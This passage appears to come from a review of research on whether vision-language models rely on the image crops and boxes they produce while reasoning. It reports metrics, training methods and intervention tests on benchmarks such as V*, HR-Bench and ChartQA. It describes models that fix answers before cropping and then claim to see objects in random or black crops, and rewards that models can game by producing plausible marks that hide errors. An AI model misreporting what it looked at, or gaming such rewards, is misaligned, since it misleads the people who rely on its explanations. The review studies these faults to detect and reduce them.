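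The choice of replacement also matters. With black images and no forced answer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, about twice its score with random crops. In one run, it apologized for a technical problem with the image and worked out the material of a glove from the original photograph. Given random noise for the same question, DeepEyes wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material", as though the crop had confirmed it.

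### How much each crop adds

Replacing every crop changes the rest of the run, because the model reacts to each one. To isolate a single crop, Wang and colleagues stop the run just after it arrives, add a marker that opens the answer, and read the model's probabilities for the answer options. They compute the gap between the correct option and the strongest wrong one:

g = p(correct option) − p(strongest wrong option)

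The gap runs from −1 to 1. The Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) of a crop is the difference between the gap after the real crop and the gap after a random one:

VEG = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

Suppose the sales question has the four years as options. Before cropping, a model gives 2023 a probability of 0.50 and 2024 a probability of 0.30, a gap of 0.20. After it receives the crop it requested, which shows the tops of the bars, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.06, a gap of 0.84. If it makes the same request but receives a random crop, which shows the legend, they are 0.60 and 0.25, a gap of 0.35. The requested crop raises the gap by 0.64, while the random crop raises it by 0.15. The VEG is the difference between the gaps after the two crops, 0.84 − 0.35 = 0.49.

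DeepEyes's average gap on V* rose by 0.412 after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one, so 87% of the apparent benefit did not depend on what the crop contained.

| Model | Crops with almost no effect | Crops with a substantial effect | Saturated crops | Average VEG | Average VEG, unsaturated crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 81% | 13% | 37% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 29% | 64% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
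| Mini-o3 | 29% | 34% | 21% | 0.06 | 0.08 |

"Almost no effect" means a VEG between −0.01 and 0.01, and "substantial" means a VEG above 0.1 or below −0.1. A crop is saturated if the gap was already above 0.95 before the model received the crop. At a gap of 0.97, even a perfect crop can add only 0.03.

Saturation explains most of Qwen3-VL-8B's ineffective crops. The model often zoomed in when it already strongly favored the right answer, but when it did not, the crop helped a great deal. In DeepEyes, by contrast, 73.5% of even the unsaturated crops had almost no effect.

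Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *R²*, found a similar pattern when they ran Qwen3-VL-8B several times on each question with and without cropping. In each of seven benchmarks, at most 12.44% of the questions clearly benefited from cropping. On V* and HR-Bench, the model reliably solved more than 60% of the questions with or without it.

### Four kinds of run

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort runs into four groups:

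- **No call:** the model answered without cropping.
- **Calling without looking:** the gap was above 0.95 before the first crop, or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- **Looking without planning:** a crop helped, but the model kept cropping after the gap had passed 0.95, or it reached the limit.
- **Calibrated:** a crop helped, and the model stopped in time.

| Model, on V* | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
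|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

The "no call" share for DeepEyes is hard to reconcile with the team's own average of 1.0 crops per question, since the model almost never made a second crop. The broad pattern still holds on HR-Bench at the lower resolution, where calibrated runs made up 4.9% of the total for DeepEyes, 10.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 42.8% for Mini-o3.

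Most of the accuracy gained from cropping on V* came from the calibrated runs. They contributed 7.6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, slightly more than its net gain of 6.9, and 3.3 of Mini-o3's 5.5 points. Crops help in a minority of runs, but the average gain makes them seem helpful in general, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title.

This result follows partly from the definitions. A run is calibrated only if a crop made the correct answer more likely, and many runs in the "calling without looking" group began with the correct answer nearly certain, so the gains could hardly have come from outside the calibrated group. The sizes of the groups are more informative than which group the gains came from.

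The name "calling without looking" also does not fit every run in the group. VEG measures movement toward the correct answer, so a crop that made a wrong answer much more likely has a large negative VEG. If every crop in a run did this, the run would count as calling without looking, even though the crops had a strong effect. In runs that Qwen3-VL-8B answered incorrectly, even the most helpful crop had an average VEG of −0.43. The model was wrong on only about 9% of V* questions, so this probably does not change the totals much, but the crops in those runs are the most useful ones for understanding a mistake.

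The measure in *R²* avoids this problem because it needs no correct answer. It takes the reasoning that the model wrote after a crop and calculates how much less likely that same text would have been after a random crop of equal size:

d = ℓ(text | real crop) − average ℓ(text | random crop)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. A high score means the model's next steps depended on the crop, whether or not they led to the right answer. However, the score covers only the text between the crop and the next request or the final answer, so a model could describe a crop accurately, get a high score, and then give the answer it already had.

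### Answers settled before the first crop

A model sometimes states its answer before it zooms in. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example from DeepEyes in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*. When asked about the color of a cart, DeepEyes wrote that the cart was green, chose option D, and only then requested a crop.

The team used a language model to find such early answers in V* runs and compare them with the final ones. In a separate test, they replaced the first crop with either a correct crop, centered on the object in question, or a random crop without it. They checked whether the model's next response described the object as visible. FaithTwI in the table is the team's own model.

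| Model | Gave an answer before the first crop | Kept that answer | Reported the object in a random crop | Denied the object in a correct crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 88.0% | 95.2% | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 21.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 8.2% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 20.4% | 89.5% | 2.2% | 8.7% |

On about 84% of all questions, DeepEyes gave its final answer before it had received any crop. This alone does not prove that the crop was useless, since a careful person might also form an opinion and keep it because a closer look supported it. But a careful person would reconsider if the closer look showed something else, whereas DeepEyes reported the object in nearly every random crop and in 98.0% of crops that were completely black.

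Answers stated before the first crop can't explain the other two models' behavior. Pixel Reasoner usually stated no answer that early, yet it reported the object in more than half of the random crops and 95.1% of the black ones. CodeV's developers had rewarded it for cropping the right region, but it usually reported that the object was absent. In one example, it cropped the correct area, wrote that the object was missing, zoomed in again and answered correctly. Four human annotators checked a sample of the language model's judgments and agreed with it on 95.6% of the replaced crops.

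A model's final answer also sometimes differs from the one it gave before cropping. *SIEVES* (2026) replayed 36,547 stored runs of Pixel Reasoner, stopping each at any answer given before the first crop. Of the 6,183 early answers that could be compared with the final ones, 16% were different. The crops may have caused these changes, or the model may have revised its answer as it continued to write.

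### Training on questions that need a crop

To find out where this behavior comes from, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on questions and receives a reward for correct answers. During training, its accuracy on V* without crops rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. It also reported the object more often in crops that didn't contain it, rising from 51.7% of those crops to 100%.

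The team's explanation is that the model could answer more and more of the training questions from the full image. On those questions, it earned the same reward whether or not it read the crop. They designed a method, adaptive data selection, that keeps only questions on which a crop still helps:

1. A segmentation model finds small objects, at most 64 by 64 pixels, in large images. A language model writes questions about their details and checks that each has a clear answer.
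2. At every training step, the current model tries candidate questions twice over, first from the full image alone and then from the full image together with the correct crop.
3. A question enters training only if accuracy with the crop minus accuracy without it is at least a threshold δ.
4. During training, the model receives only the full image and has to find the region itself.

For example, with δ at 0.25, a question would pass if the correct crop raised accuracy from 25% to 75%. If the model later answered it correctly 70% of the time from the full image and 80% with the crop, the question would no longer pass. About 23% of the questions checked during training passed.

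With this method, a model that crops every time gets no practice at answering directly, so its accuracy without crops looks lower than it could be. The team therefore added a small bonus for correct answers without a crop. The bonus applies only when at least six of 12 attempts at a question are correct, including at least three without cropping. Beforehand, the team had trained the model on 1,000 worked examples that showed how to describe each crop and recover when a crop missed the object.

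The resulting model, FaithTwI, raised accuracy over its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 78.5% to 90.1% on V* and from 67.9% to 77.3% on the higher-resolution HR-Bench. It correctly reported whether the object was in the crop in 94.5% of cases, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes. Human annotators found that when a crop showed the wrong region, FaithTwI detected the error and zoomed in again 92.4% of the time. Turning off cropping lowered its HR-Bench accuracy from 77.3% to 71.5%, so the crops did contribute to its answers.

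The worked examples seem to matter far more than adaptive selection and the bonus for reading crops accurately. Without selection and the bonus, the model still recognized what was in the crop 91.9% of the time. Without the worked examples, it did so only 51.9% of the time and reported the object in nearly every random crop. Selection matters more for keeping crops useful. With the bonus but without selection, the model almost stopped cropping within 24 training steps, and its accuracy on the higher-resolution HR-Bench fell to 71.5%.

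The team calls a model faithful if what it writes is consistent with the crop, which is a weaker requirement than having the answer depend on the crop. FaithTwI gave an answer before its first crop about as often as Pixel Reasoner did, and kept that answer in 89.5% of those cases. Measuring VEG for FaithTwI would show how often its crops affect its preference among the options.

### An idle crop is not an unused region

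A crop is idle if replacing it leaves the answer unchanged. The model may still have used the region inside an idle crop, because it could have read that region in the full image before zooming in.

Suppose two models answer "2023" to the sales question after cropping the 2023 bar and the number above it. The first had already read the bar and the number in the full chart. The second always names the second-to-last year on the axis. A researcher could get these probabilities for "2023":

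| Full chart | Crop | Model that read the bar | Model that used the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Real | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Intact | Random | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Bar and number hidden | Random | 0.30 | 0.94 |

Replacing the crop gives the same result for both models, so this test shows only that the second look added nothing. To find out whether a model used the region at all, the researcher also has to hide that region in the full chart. The crop is a faithful highlight for the first model, even though cropping didn't help it answer, and an unfaithful one for the second.

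None of the replacement tests described here takes this extra step. VEG and the measure in *R²* both leave the full image in place, so they are good tests of whether a model needed to zoom in. But an effect near zero does not show whether the region is a good explanation of the answer.

On V*, many idle crops probably mark a region the model used. *Look at Where You Think* found in its patch experiment that Qwen3.5-4B's answers on V* depended heavily on the annotated evidence, though that test used a different model from DeepEyes and the benchmark's own boxes. DeepEyes answered 83.3% of V* questions correctly without any crop, which it could hardly have done without using the parts of the image that show the objects. Its crops are still an unreliable guide to which regions it used, because only 66.3% of its first crops contained the object in the sample that annotators checked.

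Chen and colleagues designed VisualNeedle to test the opposite case, in which the full image is too coarse to show the evidence. In 99% of its 300 questions, the evidence takes up at most 1% of the image. They replaced every crop with a black image of the same size and compared the results with those on V*.

| Model | V*, black crops | V*, real crops | VisualNeedle, no cropping | VisualNeedle, black crops | VisualNeedle, real crops |
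|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.4% | 16.3% | 12.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% | 97.4% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 31.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.7% | 93.2% | 10.8% | 10.0% | 19.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.1% on V* with only the question and no image, so the full image alone was enough for about three quarters of the gain it made with the image and real crops. On VisualNeedle, nearly all of the gain came from real crops. The same model can therefore depend heavily on its crops for one set of questions and very little for another.

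Even on VisualNeedle, a crop that contains the evidence may not have led to the answer. GPT-5.4 made at least one crop covering the whole target in 77.0% of its runs, almost the same rate as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but answered only 31.2% of questions correctly. It also averaged 11 crops per question, and replacing them all at once can show that they mattered together but not which one explains the answer.

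### What to expect on charts

The causal audit has no separate result for charts. Wang and colleagues do not describe the images in their five benchmarks or break down results by image type. VisualNeedle consists of street views, documents, shelves, bookcases and maps. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues included infographics, documents and some chart questions in their training data, but they used only V* to test whether models read their crops accurately.

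*Q-CueGraph* (Zhang and Pan, 2026) provides indirect evidence on charts. Separate software chose a crop, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B received only that crop. This raised accuracy on V* from 69.6% to 83.2%. On 2,500 ChartQA questions, however, accuracy fell from 78.5% with the full chart to 44.5% with the best crop tried, which was the middle of the chart. Crops chosen for the actual question scored 24.6%, and crops chosen for a different question scored 23.8%, so the selection method worked poorly on charts.

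A smaller version of the full chart is the more useful comparison. Shrinking charts to at most 512 pixels on their longer side lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 75.1%. If the model can read most of these charts at that size, zooming in will seldom add much. Many crops on ordinary charts therefore probably don't change the answer, even when they mark exactly the bar or label the model read before zooming in.

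Denser charts may behave more like VisualNeedle. *OpenVisTool* (2026) instructs a model to crop a chart that has several subplots, a dense legend or small tick labels. If a model can't read a tick label until it zooms in, replacing the crop is a fair test of whether it used the label. But even if the crop is essential, the answer may also depend on parts of the chart outside it, such as a bar that the model compared with the label. Systems such as *CURV* (2026) keep the full chart in view alongside the enlarged regions, so the model can still use those parts.

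## Can a model be trained to mark the regions it uses?

If a model's marks often have little to do with its answers, developers can try to change that in training. They can train the model on worked examples that include the right regions, or reward it for marking well. Both methods need a definition of a good mark, and most developers have counted a mark as good if a person would accept it. Such training can make marks more plausible. To find out whether it also makes them faithful, researchers have to alter the marked regions after training and check whether the answers change.

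### Worked examples on charts

The simplest recipe teaches a model to write the boxes first and then the answer, as one piece of text. Training lowers the sum

L = −Σ ln p(box token) − Σ ln p(answer token)

where each probability depends on the figure, the question and the tokens written so far. The answer can draw on the boxes because they come first, but it can also draw on the rest of the figure. A model that learned to box and to answer as two separate skills could reach the same low loss as one that reads its answer from the boxed area.

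*ChartPoint* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025) makes the boxes part of the model's reasoning. Some steps locate something on the chart, and others reason about what the model has found. After a locating step, the model writes a box, software draws it on the chart, and the model receives the marked chart as new input. On a version of the sales chart without printed values, the model might box the label "2023", then the top of the bar, then the matching height on the axis, and answer "300".

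An automatic pipeline produced the training boxes. A language model received the code that draws a chart, wrote a question and a solution, and edited the code so that a special character appeared at each place a locating step in the solution referred to. Text-recognition software then found that character in the redrawn chart to position the box. About 19,200 of 66,800 charts passed every stage, and experts judged the boxes good enough in 91% of a sample of 100.

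The table shows accuracy on ChartQA and on ChartBench, whose charts have no printed values. The last two rows are alternatives, each added to the general chart training.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B, ChartQA | Qwen2-VL-7B, ChartBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ChartQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ChartBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.16% | 58.90% | 86.38% | 61.67% |
| General chart training | 83.74% | 60.39% | 86.52% | 62.68% |
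| With text-only reasoning | 84.11% | 60.76% | 86.64% | 62.98% |
| With boxes in the reasoning | 85.30% | 62.61% | 87.74% | 65.95% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 3.0 points higher on ChartBench and 1.1 points higher on ChartQA when it reasoned with boxes than when it reasoned with text alone. The gain was larger on ChartBench, where the model could not read the answer off a printed label.

These gains could arise because each redrawn box guides the next step, or because learning to locate bars and axis values made the model better at reading charts in general. The method helped little or not at all with Qwen-VL and ChartMoE, two models that were poor at locating things, which fits both explanations. A researcher could help separate them by moving the second box to the top of the 2022 bar. A model that follows its marks should then answer "180". The main experiments by Xu and colleagues measure accuracy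 and do not include such a test.

*CURV* describes a similar loop with two training stages. In the first, the model receives a correct reasoning step and learns to mark the part of the chart the step concerns. In the second, it writes both the steps and the marks, and the software returns the chart with the current region highlighted, boxed or enlarged. The mark can therefore move with the reasoning, for example from the legend to a bar. The training charts are synthetic, so the correct positions are known exactly.

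With highlighting, this training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 72.5% to 75.0% on ChartQA, from 32.5% to 36.7% on CharXiv and from 21.6% to 25.1% on ChartMuseum. But the trained models did better when they answered directly or reasoned in text alone than when they had to write marks as they reasoned. *CURV* attributes this to misplaced early boxes causing errors in later steps, and concludes that marking works better as a training signal than as part of answering.

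This is a problem for anyone who wants the marks as explanations. A user can have the marks with a less accurate answer, or take the direct answer and ask for a box afterwards, when it can no longer affect that answer. But if the paper's explanation is right, the marks do affect the answers, since a box the model ignored could not mislead it. The extra writing might also lower accuracy by itself, as it may have done in LongChart VQA. Comparing correct, misplaced and missing marks in the same trained model would show how much of the loss comes from misplaced marks and how much from the extra writing.

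### What a reward for cropping teaches

Reinforcement learning can train a model to mark regions without example boxes, by rewarding results. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu and colleagues examined what two crop-requesting models, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, had learned from such rewards.

The team altered either the crops or the written reasoning and kept the other fixed. They made wrong crops by randomly shifting and resizing the model's box until it hardly overlapped the original. In two other tests, they filled the crop with random noise or hid the annotated evidence inside it. If the crop contained no evidence, they hid a random patch instead. They altered the text by having GPT-4o insert one mistake that favored a wrong answer option. The table shows the change in accuracy on the V* photographs, in percentage points, for runs that included a crop. The last row shows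 results for a model the team trained with a new reward.

| Model | Accuracy, nothing altered | Wrong crop | Noise crop | Evidence in crop hidden | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 89.0% | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −13.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 87.4% | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 | −8.2 |
| Model with the new reward | 91.1% | −3.7 | −3.1 | −2.6 | −17.8 |

For DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, none of the altered crops had a statistically significant effect on V*, while the altered text clearly did.

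The gap between text and crops is real, but the comparison favors text because the inserted mistake points to a particular wrong answer, while a wrong crop only shows something irrelevant. A crop edited to show the wrong color or number would be a closer match. Keeping the text fixed may also hide some of the crop's influence, because a sentence the model has already written, such as "the crop shows a green cart", stays in place when the crop is replaced.

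Liu and colleagues blame the rewards, which encourage a model to include crops regardless of what the crops show. Their experiment supports this, since rewarding the model for cropping seems to have made its crops worse. They trained several versions of the same starting model with different rewards, then asked GPT-4o to answer the V* questions from the crops alone. The crops were sufficient for 28.8% of questions when the model was rewarded for correct answers and correct format, but for only 7.9% with Pixel Reasoner's reward, which adds an incentive to crop.

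### A reward for sufficient and small crops

The new reward adds a term for the quality of the crops:

r = r_accuracy + r_format + α · r_s · r_m

Here r_s is 1 if a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The team set α to 0.5. The remaining factor, r_m, rewards small crops:

r_m = average number of crop tokens across attempts / number of crop tokens in this attempt

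and cannot exceed 2. The average covers eight attempts at the same question. The example below uses four attempts at "Which year had the highest sales?", on the sales chart without printed values.

| Crop | Tokens | r_s | r_m | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tops of the bars, no year labels | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All four bars and their labels | 200 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Bars, labels and vertical axis | 300 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
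| Whole chart | 600 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The smallest crop earns nothing because nobody could name the year from it. Among the other three, the tightest earns the most.

Without r_m, the last three crops would receive the same reward, and the whole image would be the safest choice because it cannot leave out any evidence. When the team removed r_m, the model did request the entire image about twice per question, so its crops on V* added up to 199% of the image's area. With r_m, it made one crop per question, covering 4.3% of the image on average.

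Small crops can leave out information needed to answer questions about several objects. On HR-Bench at the lower resolution, small crops were sufficient for 32% of such questions, compared with 61% for crops of the whole image. Many chart questions involve several objects, so the same reward might lead a model to crop the bar that answers the question and leave out the bars needed for comparison.

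### Better crops with little more influence

The new reward greatly improved a judge's ratings of the crops. Liu and colleagues started from the same kind of model and training data as Pixel Reasoner, so Pixel Reasoner is the closest comparison. In the table, a crop is relevant if it supports the answer the model gave, and sufficient if the judge can answer correctly from it.

| Model, on V* | Relevant, GPT-4o | Sufficient, GPT-4o | Sufficient, human annotators | Share of image cropped |
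|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 50.0% | 59.4% | 56.5% | 0.7% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 26.2% | 41.0% | 43.7% | 9.9% |
| Model with the new reward | 61.3% | 75.9% | 71.7% | 4.3% |

The share of sufficient crops rose from 41.0% to 75.9%, and human annotators found a similar improvement. Yet crops of the wrong place lowered the new model's accuracy by only 3.7 points, up from 1.6 before, and it answered 87.4% of the questions correctly with them. With its own crops, its accuracy was 91.1%, so it must have answered at least 15% of the questions correctly from crops that GPT-4o found insufficient.

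On V*, 3.7 points is seven of 191 questions. The team's test gives the reported p-value of 0.0156 if seven right answers became wrong and no wrong answers became right, since 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.0156. This is reasonable evidence that the crops had some effect on the new model, but weak evidence that they had more effect than in Pixel Reasoner, which had a net loss of three right answers. The noise and hidden-evidence tests also showed effects in this direction, but neither was significant. On HR-Bench, the average effect of wrong crops was not significant at either resolution, although the judged quality of the crops had risen by about ten points at both.

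The new model also became more sensitive to altered text. A mistake in the text lowered accuracy about five times as much as a wrong crop did, both before and after training. That ratio should have fallen if training had shifted the model's reliance from its words to its crops.

The formula helps explain the mismatch because its sufficiency term measures whether Qwen2.5-VL-72B can use the crop, but no term measures whether the model in training uses it. A model can earn the full reward by reading the answer from the complete photograph and then cropping the right place for the judge. V* makes this easy because models can answer most of its questions without a crop. Adaptive data selection reduces this opportunity by training only on questions that still need one.

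The reward did not reduce accuracy. The new model scored 91.1% across all V* questions, compared with 85.9% for Pixel Reasoner, and was also slightly ahead on HR-Bench. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship, across models and tasks, between the judged quality of crops and accuracy, so a developer cannot assume that improving one will improve the other.

### Rewarding the heat map instead

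*Saliency-R1* bases its reward on a heat map computed from inside the model. The map improves on plain attention by counting what each image token contributes as well as how much attention it receives. For every head and layer, the method multiplies the attention weight by the content the head passes on, then measures how far the result pushes the model towards the next word.

The method also follows information through the written reasoning. It multiplies the attention from the reasoning to the image by the attention from the answer to the reasoning. The resulting map shows what could have reached the answer through the reasoning. Measuring this route doesn't restrict the model to it, so the model can still take information for its answer directly from the image.

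The reward is the share of the heat that falls inside a human-drawn box:

r_map = heat inside the box / heat in the whole image

This measure corresponds to precision, though the paper calls it recall. A map can score 1 while missing most of the evidence. If the human box covered all four bars of the sales chart, a map that highlighted only one of them would get the full reward.

The training set has about 8,000 questions on photographs, documents and infographics. The first two measures in the table come from the test portion of the same collection.

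| Model | Heat inside the box | Hottest point inside the box | Accuracy on ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.3% | 24.5% | 84.0% |
| Trained without the map reward | 25.3% | 32.6% | 87.9% |
| Trained with the map reward | 30.1% | 38.6% | 88.2% |

Over half of the improvement in the heat maps, and nearly all of the gain on ChartQA, came without the map reward. The reward made more difference on other benchmarks, with an average advantage of 1.5 points over nine of them. A version rewarded only for the map, not for correct answers, averaged just 0.6 points less than the full model. Looking in the right place and answering correctly therefore seem somewhat related, although both versions had first learned from about 273,000 worked examples.

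Unlike most work of this kind, *Saliency-R1* includes an intervention after training, adding random noise at two strengths either inside or outside the human-annotated boxes. The milder noise inside the boxes lowered the original model's accuracy by 10.0 points, from 70.8% to 60.8%, and the trained model's by 16.4 points, from 74.4% to 58.0%. The trained model evidently depended more on the annotated evidence. The paper also reports that noise outside the boxes hurt the trained model less, but the stronger noise there lowered both models' accuracy by 15.4 points.

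This is better evidence of dependence than a higher overlap score, but it does not show that the map reward was responsible. The comparison is with the original model, and the version trained without the map reward might have changed in the same way. The noise also covered the regions people had marked, whereas testing the heat map would require altering the regions it highlights.

The team ran such a test on the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Removing the most highlighted 5% of pixels from photographs reduced the scaled probability score of the model's text to 71, compared with 84 when raw attention maps were used to choose the pixels. The score with the intact image is 100. This result may not hold after training, because the map counts only the direct contribution of each image token and leaves out information that first passes through other tokens. A model rewarded for its map could learn to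 make direct contributions come from inside the box while the information that decides the answer passes through other tokens. Repeating the removal test on the trained model would show whether the map was still as faithful.

### The trouble with copying human boxes

A reward that depends only on the answer and the box is the same for two models that give the same answers and boxes, however differently they work. It can even train a model to replace a faithful mark with one that is only plausible. Suppose the question is "What were sales in 2023?" and the annotator has boxed the bar. A model that reads the printed 300 and marks that number has an IoU of zero with the annotation and gets no reward for its mark. If it still reads the number but learns to mark the bar, it gets the full reward.

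The same thing can happen with wrong answers. If a model reads the 2024 bar by mistake, answers "240" and marks that bar, the mark reveals the error. Rewarding the model for marking the correct evidence would teach it to mark the 2023 bar even when it answers "240", which would hide the error. Boxes from an AI system have the same limitation if that system is given the correct answer first, as in the data pipeline of Faithful-MR1.

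Learning to mark the evidence may change how a model reads a figure. The ChartBench gains and the noise test give this some support, since both suggest that training on regions can accompany better use of them. VIGOR's results suggest otherwise, because training for better grounding left attention maps almost unchanged. Even if learning to mark evidence often changes how models read, a matching reward does not require the marks and the reading to change together, so developers would have to test each trained model.

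### Rewarding dependence

Developers could instead put the test into the reward. Let a be the model's answer, I_R the chart redrawn with a change inside the marked region, and I_C the chart redrawn with a control change elsewhere. A reward for dependence would be

r_dep = p(a | I_C) − p(a | I_R)

which is the controlled effect from the removal test. On a sales chart without printed values, suppose a model answers "2023" and marks the 2023 bar. The change inside the region lowers 2023 to 200, and the control lowers 2021 to 20. A model that compares the bars might give "2023" a probability of 0.95 on the control chart and 0.05 on the other, for a reward of 0.90. A model that always names the second-to-last year would give 0.95 both times and earn nothing, although its box is just as plausible.

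A model could learn to earn the reward by changing its answer whenever a gray patch covers the box it drew, without reading the chart. Redrawing the chart so that the correct answer changes avoids using a patch, and the developer can also require the model to get the new answer right.

Marking the whole chart would also guarantee that every important change falls inside the region, so the reward would need a size penalty like the one Liu and colleagues used. Printed values that repeat the heights of the bars would cause the same problem as in any removal test. The method would also take a lot of compute, since eight attempts per question with two redrawn charts each would add 16 model runs to every question.

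### Showing the answer only what the model marked

The strictest design removes everything outside the marked region before the model answers, as CoExVQA does for documents. The model then depends on that region by design and doesn't have to learn to use it.

Limiting a model to marked regions can greatly reduce its accuracy. CoExVQA did worse than a similar model that read the full page, and in the Q-CueGraph experiments even the best single crop lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ChartQA by 34 points. A model trained to choose its own regions might lose much less, and allowing several regions should also help.

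Even this design explains only part of the process, because the selector that chooses the region normally has access to the whole figure and the question. On the sales chart, it could compare all four bars, identify 2023 as the answer and pass on only a tiny crop of the label "2023". The answering part would depend entirely on that crop, and hiding it would destroy the answer, but the highlight would omit the bars that determined the choice. To detect their influence, a researcher would have to change the bar heights in the full chart and see whether the selector picks a different label.
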